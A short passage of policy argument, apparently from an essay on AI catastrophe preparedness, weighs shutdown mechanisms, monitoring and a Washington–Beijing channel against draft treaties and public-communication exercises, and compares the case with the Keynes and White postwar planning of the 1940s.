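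The objection is more serious for some kinds of preparation than for others. Shutdown mechanisms, monitoring and a working channel between Washington and Beijing would help prevent a disaster as well as respond to one. Draft treaties do little for prevention unless governments are willing to adopt them early, and exercises in how to describe a crisis to the public do even less. A government worried about complacency could therefore spend most of its effort on the first three, and adopt parts of a draft treaty as soon as other governments would accept them.

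The planners of the 1940s did not face this problem. The depression and the war had already begun when Keynes and White wrote their drafts, so planning for the aftermath could not make either more likely.
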